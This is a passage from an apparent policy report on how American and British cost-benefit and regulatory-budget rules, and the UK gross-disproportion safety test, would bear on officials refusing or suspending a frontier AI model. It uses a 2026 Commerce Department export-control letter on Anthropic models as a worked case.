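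| EU AI Act, Article 93 (in force) | European Commission | Commission | Measure is "necessary and appropriate"; serious concern of systemic risk for mitigation requests | Yes, through proportionality, without a required money figure |
| California SB 53 (in force) and New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | No official can refuse a model | Does not arise | None for refusal | Does not arise |

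## US cost-benefit orders and the decisions they reach

None of the American powers described so far expressly requires officials to estimate in dollars what a refusal would cost. That duty comes from executive orders, which are a president's instructions to the government's own agencies, and it applies to almost every federal agency. Whether it covers a refusal depends on the distinction between rules and orders in American administrative law, where "order" has a different meaning. Presidents designed the cost-benefit duties for rules, which set future requirements, usually for a whole class of firms. A decision to refuse one frontier model would usually be an order, which decides an individual case.

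### How a rule passes through the White House

Executive Order 12866, which President Clinton signed in September 1993, still sets the procedure for reviewing agency rules. ASPE, the federal health department's policy office, hosts the original text as *Executive Order #12866*. An agency sends OIRA a list of its planned rules, marking those it considers significant, and OIRA has ten working days to add others. A rule is significant if it may affect the economy by $100 million or more a year or materially harm part of it, conflict with another agency's work, change the budget of federal benefit programmes, or raise novel legal or policy issues. A rule on frontier models would almost certainly be significant whatever it cost, because it would raise novel issues.

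The agency then assesses the costs and benefits of each significant rule. For rules above the $100 million threshold, it must also quantify them where feasible and compare the draft with reasonable alternatives. The method comes from Circular A-4, a manual issued by the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the president's budget office, which includes OIRA. For effects above $1 billion, the circular requires a formal quantitative analysis of uncertainty. The effects of a rule that could keep a leading model off the market would easily exceed that amount, so the agency would have to do this analysis for a danger with no track record.

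Under President Clinton's 1993 order, an agency may act "only upon a reasoned determination" that the benefits of a rule justify its costs. President Reagan's 1981 order, which it replaced, required benefits to "outweigh" costs. Because the 1993 order uses "justify" and recognises that some costs and benefits are difficult to quantify, an agency can satisfy it with a reasoned argument about a danger nobody can measure. The benchmark in the FRONTIER Act returns to "outweigh". Statutes take priority over the 1993 order, so if Congress has told an agency to ignore costs when it sets a standard, the agency must still do so.

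OIRA reviews the draft next. It sends the package to other agencies, the White House policy councils and legal offices, as OMB's *Interim Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14215* (2025) describes. Reviewers check the analysis and whether the rule fits the President's priorities. Companies can request a meeting to present their views, so a developer could show the White House a forecast of its lost revenue before the public has seen the draft. OIRA may clear the rule with or without changes, the agency may withdraw it, or OIRA may return it with a public letter. Accepted grounds for a return include an inadequate analysis and a standard that the analysis does not justify.

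The review may take up to 90 days, and the OMB director can extend it once by 30. Clinton's order lets an agency publish if the time runs out and OIRA has not returned the draft. OMB's 2025 guidance leaves out that exception and tells agencies to publish only after OIRA has finished. If the agency and OIRA cannot agree, the President decides, or the Vice President on his behalf.

After this first review, the agency publishes the proposal, normally takes public comments for at least 60 days, revises the text and sends the final version back to OIRA. Two full reviews and one 60-day comment period add up to 240 days, not counting drafting. The rule becomes final only after the second review, and companies can then challenge it in court. They cannot sue for a breach of the executive order itself, because under its last provisions it creates no enforceable rights. They have to rely on a statute,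 but the agency's analysis will usually be in the record before the judges.

### Ten rules out for each one in

The second Trump administration kept this procedure and added a limit on the total cost of regulation. Executive Order 14192 of 31 January 2025, *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (Federal Register, 2025), requires an agency to identify at least ten regulations for repeal for each new one it issues. For the 2025 fiscal year, the net cost of all new and repealed regulations had to be significantly below zero. From 2026 the OMB director gives each agency a yearly cost allowance, which the agency may exceed only if a law requires the regulation or the director approves in writing. The George Washington University Regulatory Studies Center's *2025 Regulatory Year in Review* (2026) describes such measures as procedural constraints on regulatory output.

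A cap of this kind is a regulatory budget, which, unlike cost-benefit analysis, counts only costs. Suppose a licensing rule for frontier models would cost developers and users $300 million a year for ten years and prevent expected losses of $1 billion a year. A cost-benefit analysis favours the rule by $700 million a year. Under the budget, the rule counts as a charge of about $2.1 billion, the present value of its costs at the 7 per cent discount rate that OMB prescribes. The charge is the same whether the rule prevents nothing or a disaster that would kill a million people. The agency has to find matching savings or room in its allowance.

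OMB's *Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14192* (2025) says that the budget has no effect on how agencies consider benefits. That is true of Clinton's order, which still applies in full. But an agency must now also stay within the budget, and a rule with large, well-measured net benefits can still exceed it. A defensible estimate of the risk helps an agency's case everywhere in the process except the budget.

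The accounting rules widen the imbalance for AI. Following Circular A-4, costs include opportunity costs, meaning the value of what people would otherwise have done. The budget would therefore include the forgone benefits of a model that a rule kept off the market, but not the reduced risk of catastrophe. A later administration that relaxed the rule could also claim the recovered value as savings, because OMB counts the full value of previously forgone activities when a regulation allows them. Relaxing a rule on frontier models could give a department a large credit to offset the costs of other regulations.

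The order leaves several ways around the cap. OMB can give agencies extra time to find offsets for emergency rules, and agencies can save surplus repeals for later or, with the OMB director's approval, use another agency's. A repeal doesn't have to be significant to count, so ten small paperwork cuts would meet the ratio, though offsetting the cost of an expensive rule would be harder. OMB decides most of these cases, so the cap restricts rules the White House dislikes more than rules it wants.

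Review deadlines also favour removing rules over adding them. A memorandum of 21 October 2025 gives OIRA 28 days to review most deregulatory actions, according to JD Supra's *Speeding Up Deregulation*, while review of a new significant rule can still take the full 90 days.

### Circular A-4 and the independent agencies

In Order 14192, Trump also told OMB to revoke the Biden administration's 2023 rewrite of the manual, Circular A-4, and restore the 2003 version. OMB did so on 12 February 2025, according to a list of the year's regulatory orders on Notice & Comment, the blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*.

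The two versions differ most visibly in the discount rate, which determines how much a future gain is worth today. The 2023 circular used 2 per cent as its default, whereas agencies now report results at 3 and 7 per cent. Preventing a $1 billion loss twenty years from now is worth about $673 million at 2 per cent and $258 million at 7 per cent. If the loss is three years away, the figures are $942 million and $816 million. The change therefore weakens the case for climate rules much more than the case for a rule against a near-term AI disaster. Under either version, the lack of a probability for that disaster matters more than the discount rate. The old circular allows for benefits that cannot be quantified and suggests break-even analysis for them.

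Trump's Executive Order 14215 of 18 February 2025, *Ensuring Accountability for All Agencies* (Federal Register, 2025), extended OIRA review to independent regulatory agencies, such as the Federal Trade Commission and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Clinton had exempted. The only remaining exemption is for the Federal Reserve's monetary policy, and OMB required full compliance by 21 April. The change would not affect the FRONTIER Act, which gives its powers to the Commerce Department, because that department was always subject to review. It matters more for proposals to create a separate AI commission with some independence from the president. Unless Congress exempted it by statute, such a commission would now have to send its rules to OIRA.

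### Is refusing one model a regulation?

Clinton's order defines a regulation as an agency statement of "general applicability and future effect" that is meant to have the force of law. A denial or suspension addressed to one company about one model is not generally applicable, so the order's cost test doesn't apply to it, even if the decision costs billions. The $100 million threshold only determines which rules count as significant.

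Trump's order defines "regulation" much more widely. It covers agency statements of "general or particular applicability" and lists administrative orders, guidance documents and memoranda as examples, whether or not the agency followed the usual rulemaking procedure. Under that wording, an agency order suspending a single model is a regulation, and the agency would have to repeal ten others and find savings to match its cost.

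OMB's guidance limits the ten-for-one requirement to actions that are significant under the 1993 order, or to significant guidance, and only if they impose costs. Administrative orders count if they are "functionally equivalent" to one of these. OMB's example is a federal public health order, which can bind millions of people without technically being a rule. An order to one developer looks quite different. OMB also excludes warning letters and letters that settle fact-specific cases from its definition of significant guidance, which suggests that it did not have individual decisions in mind.

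The better reading is that the requirement covers a single order addressed to every model above some level of capability, but not the refusal of one named model. The other reading is arguable. An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act would by default reach some later models too, and it could affect thousands of businesses that had built on the suspended one, so an OIRA official could call it functionally equivalent to a rule. OMB told agencies to consult OIRA about doubtful cases before publication, so the office that administers the budget would also decide how far it extends.

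The orders also contain exemptions that could matter when a regulator refuses a model on security grounds. Trump's order exempts regulations issued with respect to a military, national security, homeland security or foreign affairs function. Clinton's order has no general exemption for national security. It exempts military and foreign affairs rules, except those on the import or export of non-defence goods and services. The Commerce Department's export controls mostly cover commercial products with possible military uses, so a general export rule on commercial AI models would need a cost-benefit analysis and OIRA's clearance under Clinton's order.

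OMB made the security exemption from the budget harder to use than the order suggests. A benefit-cost analysis has to show that better security is the regulation's main direct benefit. For a binding rule, OIRA must also agree that there is good cause to skip public notice and comment, so a security rule that went through the normal public process would not qualify. For other regulations, OIRA must instead agree that applying the ten-for-one order would be impracticable or against the public interest.

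| | Clinton's order (12866) | Trump's order (14192) | OMB's guidance on Trump's order |
|---|---|---|---|
| What an agency must show | Benefits justify costs | Ten repeals and a cost offset | The same, with exceptions |
| Decisions it reaches | Statements of general applicability with the force of law | Statements of general or particular applicability, including administrative orders | Significant actions that impose costs; administrative orders if functionally equivalent |
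| Security exemption | Military and foreign affairs only; export rules for non-defence goods stay in | Military, national security, homeland security, foreign affairs | A benefit-cost analysis must show that security is the main direct benefit, and OIRA must agree |
| Refusal of one named model | Not reached | Reached on the wording, unless exempt | Probably not reached |

### The June letter and the rules a statute would require

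The June 2026 directive to Anthropic was an "is-informed" letter, as Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains. With such a letter, the department can require one company to get a licence without publishing a rule. According to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*, the letter relied on a statute about emerging technologies and a regulation that allows these individual notices. The government did not publish the letter at the time, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes.

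Clinton's order did not cover this instruction to a single company, and Trump's probably did not either, since the letter was not equivalent to a general rule and was issued on national security grounds. If anyone had insisted that the letter was a regulation, the department would have needed the benefit-cost analysis that OMB requires for the exemption. The controls lasted 18 days, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), while a single OIRA review may last 90 days.

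An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog doubts that giving people access to a model counts as an "export", and considers whether the Commerce Department could have added the models to its list of controlled items instead of sending a letter. Changing that list normally takes a published rule, and because the products are not defence goods, a significant change would have to pass the 1993 cost test. The letter had the weaker legal footing but required no such analysis. There is no evidence that officials chose it for that reason, but the duties give agencies a reason to act through individual letters, where they explain less, instead of through a rule that every developer can read beforehand.

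A statute would bring the cost-benefit duties back. The FRONTIER Act calls for rules on licensing verifiers within 180 days of enactment, and these would be general, binding and almost certainly significant. OMB requires the analysis even when Congress has ordered the rule. An agency must also compare the first rule under a new statute with a world without that statute, so Commerce would have to report the costs imposed by Congress as well as those from the department's own choices. Two full OIRA reviews and a comment period would not fit within 180 days, so Commerce and OIRA would have to shorten them, or Commerce might issue an interim rule and take comments afterwards.

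The same costs would go into the regulatory budget. Because the bill sets both a requirement and a deadline, OMB would treat the licensing rules as required by statute, and Commerce could issue them before finding its offsets. It would still have to find the offsets as soon as practicable, and any optional provisions it added might not get the extra time. A cabinet department counts as one agency under the order, so Commerce could offset the licensing rules by repealing rules from its fisheries service, although routine annual catch limits don't qualify as offsets.

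### How a rule can settle later refusals

Cost-benefit duties can affect a refusal years before anyone makes it, through the rule that defines "safe enough". In the invented trial with 40 novices, the law itself limited the help a model could give to 20 percentage points. If Congress had instead banned "unacceptable" help to novices and left the Commerce Secretary to define it, the duties could have affected that definition.

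The department drafts a rule with the same 20-point limit and makes developers prove that their models stay below it. Its economists expect this to delay four models a year by three months each while developers run larger trials, at a cost of $300 million per model. If the department instead had to prove that a model exceeded the limit, they expect only one model a year to be delayed. The analysis must compare the two versions, and the stricter one costs $900 million a year more. An OIRA reviewer will want to know what benefit justifies the extra $900 million. The department can describe the danger and calculate how large it would have to be to justify the money, but it has no measured benefit to compare with the cost.

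If the department gives way, it will carry the burden of proof in every later case, and a trial like the one with 40 novices will never be enough. Cost-benefit analysis will have decided those cases by settling who had to prove what, even though no official will have done one for any particular model. Review could change other parts in the same way, including the size of trial that counts as adequate evidence, the list of dangerous procedures and the waiting period before release.

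Congress can limit this by writing the threshold and the burden of proof into the statute. The FRONTIER Act does so for emergency orders, for which the Secretary needs "adequate evidence", but it leaves the meaning of its benefit test largely to the licensing rules. Guidance on how to assess a model's dangers would also count as a regulatory action if it applied to developers generally, and significant guidance that imposes costs falls under the ten-for-one order. This gives the Secretary another reason not to publish assessment methods, which the bill would require emergency findings to use once published.

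### Could the analysis stop an AI rule?

In 2024 a researcher examined this question in a study posted on an online forum, going through the rulemaking process one actor at a time. The study covers only rules, and only large ones. The researcher first suspected that the method might overstate the costs of regulating AI, but came to doubt that it is skewed.

Cost-benefit analysis seemed to be mostly an afterthought within agencies. One administrative lawyer who had worked in two departments described it that way, and a published review of the evidence found that analysis rarely dictates an agency's decision. The researcher still declined to judge whether an agency might abandon or soften an AI rule because of its estimated costs and benefits, since that depends heavily on the agency's habits. Opposition from lobbyists and other departments was just as hard to assess.

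OIRA seems to be less of a threat to rules than its powers suggest. Agencies withdraw about 6 per cent of rules during review, and OIRA formally returns fewer than 1 per cent, according to a 2022 article by Susan Dudley, a former head of the office. Political support for a rule usually overrides objections to its analysis. Most analyses also contain too little information to support weakening a rule. Caroline Cecot and Robert Hahn examined 167 economically significant rules from 2015 to 2018 and found that only 37 (22 per cent) had figures for at least some costs and some benefits. OIRA does adjust narrow technical rules based on their numbers. The researcher guessed that AI rules would be broader and vaguer, but a 20-point limit on help to novices is a narrow technical standard that OIRA could adjust.

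Courts overturn about 30 per cent of the rules that companies and others challenge, but mostly for reasons other than the substance of the economic analysis. The study concluded overall that cost-benefit requirements would probably not stop frontier AI rules, with judges and a change of administration as the main uncertainties. It was based on reading and a handful of interviews, and its author acknowledged that many of the judgements came from two to four people, sometimes only one.

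The 6 per cent figure includes withdrawals for any reason, so it overstates how often poor cost-benefit results stop a rule. It also understates the overall effect of review, because it leaves out rules that agencies never submitted, expecting trouble, and rules that survived in a weaker form.

Several of the study's premises have since changed. It described a White House that wanted more regulation and a cost-benefit manual that OMB has since revoked. The threshold for the largest rules, then $200 million in annual effects, is back at $100 million. Independent agencies no longer face lighter requirements. Just before the study appeared, the Supreme Court overturned the Chevron doctrine, under which judges deferred to agencies' readings of unclear statutes. The study also mentioned that Trump's cost cap might return as a constraint, and it has, now with ten repeals for each new regulation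 instead of two.

The record of the first cap gives some reason to doubt that the new one will constrain agencies much. In a 2021 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, officials at three of five agencies said the first cap had not made them postpone rules already under way. The Coast Guard, however, set aside 13 projects. The new cap may be more of an obstacle because it requires five times as many repeals and covers more agencies, but the earlier evidence is not enough to determine how much more.

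The most important change is political. The study found that AI rules are protected because political will outweighs analysis. This still seems right, but political will can also block rules. If Congress passed an AI safety law over President Trump's veto, his OIRA would review the rules implementing it and could easily send them back for lacking a numerical estimate of the risk. An administration that wanted the rules could approve the same analysis without much trouble.

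### When one side loses its numbers

An agency can also remove figures from an analysis. In January 2026, as *The New York Times* reported, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) stopped putting a dollar value on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone in its analysis of a rule on new gas turbines, though it still put one on the costs to industry. It argued that its earlier estimates had given the public a false sense of precision, and said it would keep estimating the emissions.

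Those health benefits had been among the largest in American regulation. When the EPA tightened its limit on fine particles in 2024, it estimated net benefits of up to $46 billion in 2032, mainly from some 4,500 fewer premature deaths, against costs of about $590 million. Without a dollar value for those deaths, the same analysis would list $590 million in costs against health benefits described only in words. Clinton's order would still allow the agency to conclude that the benefits justified the costs, but a future official who wanted a weaker limit would find it much easier to conclude the opposite.

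The EPA had decades of studies linking air pollution to deaths, which critics could use to dispute the change. A rule on frontier models would start where the EPA's analysis is now, and its defenders would have no earlier estimate to restore.

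## UK impact assessment and the gross-disproportion test

British officials apply two sets of rules about cost, which place the burden of proof on opposite sides. A department that wants a new law must estimate what it will cost business and show why government should act. The operator of a mine, chemical plant or reactor must take a safety precaution unless it can show that the cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk. A new power to refuse a frontier model could follow either pattern, depending on the wording of the statute.

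### What the Better Regulation Framework covers

The first set of rules is the Better Regulation Framework, which ministers impose on their own departments. The UK Government's *Better Regulation Framework* (2023) explains it in detail. The rules apply to any "regulatory provision", meaning a statutory provision that sets or changes requirements for business or concerns their enforcement. This covers Acts of Parliament and the regulations ministers make under them, but not taxes, grants or public procurement.

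Departments measure the size of a provision by its net direct cost to business, averaged over the years it will apply. If the cost or saving exceeds £10 million a year, the department normally has to write an options assessment before ministers announce the measure as their preferred choice. It must then lay a fuller impact assessment before Parliament with the legislation. The threshold was still £10 million in February 2026, according to the Food Standards Agency's *Impact / De Minimis Assessments*. Below it, a short estimate is enough. This exemption does not apply to bills, because a bill that costs business little may create powers that later cost it a lot. A bill to license frontier models would therefore need an assessment however small its direct cost.

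The Regulatory Policy Committee, an independent advisory body, aims to give an opinion on the options assessment within 30 working days. It gives a green or red rating based on three points: the case for intervening, the range of options the department considered, and the reasons for its choice. The department's summary of the measure's wider effects gets a separate mark, from good to very weak, and a weak mark cannot by itself turn the overall rating red. The committee noted in its *RPC opinion collective redundancy options assessment* (2026) that its rating covered only the three points. It therefore judges whether a department has argued its case properly, and leaves ministers to decide whether the policy is a good one.

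### Effects without a price

Officials should express effects in money where they can, in other quantities where they cannot, and in words if neither is possible. The early options assessment must include a figure for the cost to business, even if it is only a best guess, but officials may leave other effects unquantified. An AI bill would therefore probably have figures only for its costs, as an American rule would.

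The summary table, called a scorecard, adds a smaller problem. Officials must mark each overall effect as only one of positive, negative, neutral or uncertain, where "uncertain" means the effect could fall anywhere in a very wide range. A lower chance of catastrophe is clearly good, but the size of the benefit could be almost anything, so both "positive" and "uncertain" fit. If an official picks "uncertain", the table no longer shows the one thing everybody agrees on, that the effect is good, and the official has to say so in the notes.

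If ministers have not settled how they will use a new power, the department can describe its likely effects in narrative form, with examples of their possible scale. An AI bill would probably qualify, since no one could forecast how many models a regulator would refuse. The government's stated aim for the framework is stricter. It wants new regulation only where there is "clear evidence that it will generate net positive outcomes for society". Taken literally, this is a cost test that regulation of an unquantified danger might fail. But the detailed rules do not require proposals to meet it.

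Several kinds of measure are exempt from the committee's early scrutiny. One exemption covers changes to technical standards or statutory lists that follow the advice of an independent expert body, such as reclassifying an illegal drug. An AI statute could use this by listing dangerous capabilities in a schedule and having a scientific committee recommend additions. A change would still need a final impact assessment if it cost more than £10 million a year. Ministers can also agree to skip the process in an emergency and present the analysis afterwards. Building-safety rules connected with the Grenfell Tower fire, which killed 72 people in 2017, are exempt from the committee's scrutiny at every stage. Supporters of AI regulation would be asking for similar treatment before a disaster had shown the danger was real.

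### Does refusing one model need an assessment?

An independent regulator that refused a frontier model would almost certainly not have to produce an impact assessment. The UK's impact assessment framework does not apply to provisions that regulators make themselves, although the government recommends that they follow it and some may sign up. It also excludes "individual licence decisions" and specific enforcement action as casework. Nor would there be any legislation for an assessment to accompany.

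The answer is less clear if a minister makes the decision. The definition of a regulatory provision includes any provision that takes effect through a power Parliament has given a minister, and the casework exclusion does not cover a regulator carrying out a ministerial direction. A minister's order suspending a named model could therefore count, much as President Trump's definition of a regulation arguably covers a single American order. Even a short suspension could count, because the government has removed the exception that, before 2023, kept measures lasting less than a year outside the definition. A minister who believed a model was dangerous would probably rely on the emergency exemption and publish the analysis later.

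Regulators once had a heavier duty. Under a 2015 Act, each government had to set a Business Impact Target for the cost of regulation, and from 2017 many regulators had to contribute figures. Ofcom's *Business Impact Target* records that Ofcom, the communications regulator, had to assess the economic impact on business of every qualifying provision. But the target excluded regulators' administrative work, including casework, so refusing one firm's licence would not have counted towards it.

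Parliament abolished the target in 2023. The Regulatory Policy Committee's final tally, *The increase in the cost of regulation on business* (2023), put the added burden since the 2019 election at about £17.2 billion, against a target of no increase. A statutory limit on regulatory costs had not stopped a government that wanted to regulate, which is some evidence against the strong claim that counting costs blocks regulation. However, the tally does not show which measures departments dropped to keep the total down.

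The current government has a narrower goal, set in March 2025, of cutting the administrative cost of regulation to business by 25 per cent, or £5.6 billion a year, before the end of this Parliament. By July 2026 it had identified about £2 billion in net annual savings and delivered £1.5 billion of that, according to the UK Government's *Regulation Action Plan Progress Report* (2026). The goal covers paperwork and similar burdens, so the cost of preparing safety documents for an AI regulator would count against it, but a developer's lost sales from a refusal probably would not. Unlike the American ten-for-one order, the goal doesn't require a department to find an offset for each new rule.

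### What follows from a poor assessment

A missing or weak assessment has mainly political consequences. Departments must not bring a regulatory provision to Parliament without the required documents unless they have "a valid reason". A department with a red rating may redo the work, or it may ask the Cabinet or a Cabinet committee for approval anyway, provided it reports the concerns of the Regulatory Policy Committee (RPC). Ministers can then refuse. The RPC's opinion becomes public when the measure reaches Parliament, where opponents can quote it. The RPC has no veto, whereas OIRA can return an American rule to the agency.

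The impact assessment framework gives developers no enforceable legal right. Courts cannot strike down an Act of Parliament because its impact assessment was poor. They can review ministers' regulations and individual decisions, and a poor assessment may be evidence of poor reasoning in those cases. But the lack of an assessment does not by itself make a regulation or decision unlawful.

The growth duty applies more directly to individual refusals. Since 2017, certain regulators have had to have regard to the desirability of promoting economic growth when they exercise their regulatory functions, including licensing and enforcement, and to consider whether action is needed and proportionate. An AI regulator subject to the duty would have to show that it had considered the economic loss from refusing a model, but it could refuse without estimating that loss because a duty to "have regard"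 does not require quantification. The planned Regulating for Growth Bill would require regulators to support growth actively, and would add statutory steers from ministers and new reporting duties. The government's July 2026 description of the bill mentions no cost-benefit calculation for individual cases, but a steer that named AI as a priority for growth could still make officials more reluctant to refuse a model.

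### The mine owner's burden

The second set of rules comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a case about a miner killed when an unsupported stretch of underground road gave way. The law required mine owners to make such roads secure. An owner who failed to do so could escape liability only by proving that it had not been "reasonably practicable" to prevent the breach, according to *Edwards v National Coal Board* (2017), a case note from the legal-advice charity CASCAIDr.

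The Court of Appeal held that the owner had to weigh the risk against the sacrifice, in money, time or trouble, needed to avert it. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety in Great Britain, reproduces the passage in *ALARP "at a glance"*. An owner who shows "a gross disproportion between them" has discharged the burden, but showing that the sacrifice somewhat outweighs the risk is not enough. ALARP stands for "as low as reasonably practicable", the level to which operators must reduce risk.

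The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 uses the same idea. Employers must protect workers and the public "so far as is reasonably practicable", and section 40 makes a defendant prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more. Even in a criminal trial, the defendant has to show only that this is more likely than not. The Office for Nuclear Regulation applies the same principle to nuclear sites.

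The authority for the word "gross" is weaker than its wide use suggests. SHP Online's *Legislation and proportionality* notes that *Edwards* was a personal injury claim, not a prosecution, and predates the 1974 Act. HSE acknowledges that the courts have given little guidance on what the duty means. But section 40 doesn't depend on *Edwards*, so if a court decided that ordinary disproportion was enough, the operator would still have to prove it.

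### A worked example with a disproportion factor

Safety specialists express "gross" as a number, the disproportion factor. The operator need not take a precaution if its cost divided by its benefit is higher than this factor. HSE has no formula for the factor and leaves it to judgement in each case. Its nuclear directorate, which preceded the present nuclear regulator, started from the factors in a submission to the 1987 inquiry into the Sizewell B reactor. These were up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones.

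HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* works through an example of a chemical plant with 25 years left to run. Each year there is a 1 in 100,000 chance of an explosion that would kill 20 people and injure 340. At HSE's 2003 values, which value preventing a death at about £1.34 million, removing that risk for the life of the plant is worth £9,283. Because the consequences are so severe, HSE allows that figure to be multiplied by up to about 10, so it might be reasonable to expect the company to spend around £93,000.

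Suppose a £50,000 blast wall would remove the risk. The wall costs about 5.4 times the value of the risk reduction, so an ordinary cost-benefit test would reject it. Under the gross-disproportion test, the company has to build it unless it can justify a disproportion factor below about 5.4.

Suppose the wall costs £200,000. The ratio is about 21, and the company appears to have no duty to build it. But estimates of how often rare accidents happen can easily be wrong by a factor of three. If explosions are three times as likely as the company assumed, the wall is worth about £28,000, the ratio falls to about 7 and the duty applies again. HSE therefore counts this uncertainty against the company. It does not treat a result as compelling if the ratio exceeds the disproportion factor by less than the uncertainty in the inputs, unless the company has already used the most pessimistic figures.

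A factor of 10 would reverse one of the earlier results for frontier models. The three-month refusal that forgoes $300 million for a $100 million reduction in risk fails an ordinary cost-benefit test, but it would pass easily with this factor because its cost is only three times its benefit. The refusal that guarded against a disaster killing 50 people would still fail, because its benefit was worth $500,000 and ten times that is far below $300 million.

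The factor is also useless without a probability, since ten times an unknown figure is still unknown. When the probability is unknown, the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof. A developer that had to prove gross disproportion could not meet that burden without estimating how likely its model was to contribute to a disaster, because it could not calculate the ratio, and its opponents would not have to calculate one.

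HSE's accounting rules also favour caution. They count only the operator's own costs, not those of other people such as members of the public. Applied to AI, that would exclude most of the forgone benefits, because the hours a model saves its users are not a cost to the developer. Where a shutdown merely postpones production, the operator can generally claim little more than the interest on the delayed income. A developer would reply that a frontier model is outdated within months, so delayed sales are mostly lost sales. The rules also discount future safety benefits at a lower rate than future costs. In the 2003 figures, the rate is at most 1.5 per cent for benefits and at least 3.5 per cent for costs.

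HSE does not accept a cost-benefit analysis as a reason to run a risk it considers intolerable, or to depart from good practice unless the alternative is clearly at least as effective. Its 2001 policy document *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* proposed treating the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its probability is greater than 1 in 5,000 a year. If that limit applied to AI developers, they would have to make a model that exceeded it safer or withdraw it, whatever the model was worth.

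The regulator would still have to prove that the duty applies. The UK Government's *Building our nuclear nation* (2026) summarises the case law as limiting the duty to risks that are foreseeable and not insignificant. Engineers know that chemical plants explode and only have to estimate how often, but a developer could argue that a catastrophe from its model is hypothetical. If a court agreed, the burden of proof would never pass to the developer. Evidence that a model gives novices real help with a weapon would therefore matter even under this regime, although the regulator would need only enough to show a real risk.

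### Which approach a new power would inherit

As of July 2026, Britain had no law that let an official approve or refuse a frontier model as such. The bills in the government's progress report that month cover nuclear power, water, financial services and other sectors, and none would create that power. The report's main AI proposal, an "AI Growth Lab", would instead let companies test AI products that current rules hold back. HSE also planned guidance on how safety law applies to AI.

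Existing UK powers are poorly suited to refusing a frontier model. Under the 1974 Act, an inspector can serve a prohibition notice on a work activity that the inspector believes carries a risk of serious personal injury, without having to estimate the cost. It would be hard to use such a notice against a chatbot, and harder still if the developer trains and runs its models abroad. British export controls could stop a company from sending a model abroad but would not keep one off the British market. In June 2026 British users lost access to Claude Fable 5 because of a decision in Washington.

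By default, a new power to refuse models would follow the impact-assessment approach. The bill creating it would need an impact assessment estimating the cost to business, as would any later regulations costing business more than £10 million a year. The regulator would have no duty to estimate the costs of each refusal, and the growth duty would apply only if ministers extended it to the regulator. The gross-disproportion test would apply only if Parliament brought AI developers under the 1974 Act's scheme or wrote a similar duty into the new law.

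The wording of the power would determine who bears the burden of proof. If the regulator "may refuse a licence if satisfied that the model is unsafe", the regulator loses when the evidence is inconclusive. If it "may grant a licence only if satisfied that the developer has reduced the risk so far as is reasonably practicable", the developer loses in that case. The second version would also bring in the *Edwards* test, since courts and regulators already apply it to "reasonably practicable".

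That reading may change before an AI law can adopt it. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce, led by the economist John Fingleton, argued in *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025) that government should set the national standard for tolerable risk, instead of individual regulators. In its response, the government blamed a culture of risk aversion for stretching the principle too far. Its best example is the nuclear regulator's target of 0.02 millisieverts a year for public radiation from a site, which is under 1 per cent of the average person's annual dose from all sources. The government is hardly neutral because it wants more reactors, but the figure does suggest that a burden on operators can push spending well past any measurable gain in safety. The same habit in AI regulation would produce more false refusals.

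In March 2026 the government promised to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation for the nuclear industry, and planned to finish before the end of the year. The taskforce had wanted to go further and replace gross disproportion with a broader proportionality test, according to *The Nuclear Regulation Bill* (2026), an analysis by barristers at 39 Essex Chambers. Decision-makers would weigh the hazard, the likelihood and scale of harm, the cost of the measure, and whether the measure might prevent a desirable activity. The barristers thought such a change could affect every high-hazard industry under the 1974 Act. The government is also reviewing how the ALARP principle works in defence and space.

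The most important item on the taskforce's list for a frontier model is the "desirable activity". HSE's present rules don't count what the public loses when an operator takes a precaution. Under the new test, a developer could argue that refusing its model deprives millions of people of something useful. The developer might still have to prove its case, but it could cite the large and visible benefits that the *Edwards* computation leaves out.

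## Putting a number on the benefits lost by a refusal

The argument that cost-benefit duties favour approval assumes that officials can easily count the benefits lost by a refusal. The June suspension of Claude Fable 5 is a useful test because it has clear dates and outsiders know roughly what the developer was earning. Anthropic's annualised revenue (one month's revenue multiplied by twelve) was about $47 billion in May 2026 and $65 billion in July, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic's Priciest AI Model Struggles for Adoption as Cheaper Rivals Gain Ground*, citing the *Financial Times*. The export controls lasted 18 days, so if all of Anthropic's sales had stopped during them, the company would have lost about $2.3 billion at the May rate.

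The company's sales did not stop, because only two of its models went offline. The figure would be wrong even for a total shutdown, since revenue was growing by about 18 per cent a month and June's run rate was probably nearer $55 billion. It is best used as a deliberately high cost in a break-even calculation.

### What customers could still use

An estimate of forgone benefits compares keeping the model on sale with having users switch to the next best alternative. In June that was usually Claude Opus 4.8, which stayed available according to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, or a rival such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5. *Fable 5 vs GPT 5.5* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Fable 5 led GPT-5.5 on every major benchmark, so users did lose something. How much they lost depends on how much better Fable 5 was at the work they gave it.

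Spending data give a much lower estimate of the revenue loss. Ramp, a payments company, tracks what American businesses spend on AI. Ramp Economics Lab's *Cracks in the AI thesis* reports that, in the month after Fable 5 returned, the model accounted for 11.4 per cent of what firms in one sample spent on Anthropic's models, but only 6 per cent of the tokens, the units of text that developers charge for. Applying the 11.4 per cent share to the $2.3 billion gives about $260 million. Fable 5 therefore cost about twice as much per token as Anthropic's other models. Customers who moved the same work to those models would still have paid Anthropic about half as much, which would cut its loss to roughly $130 million.

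This figure is rough. Ramp's sample leans towards technology firms, so the true share may be lower, but the data are from July, when interest in a new model may already have faded. The loss was certainly not zero. Zhao, in *AI商业模式遭冲击？*, a Chinese article that also relays *Financial Times* reporting, reports that the withdrawal clearly slowed Anthropic's revenue growth in June.

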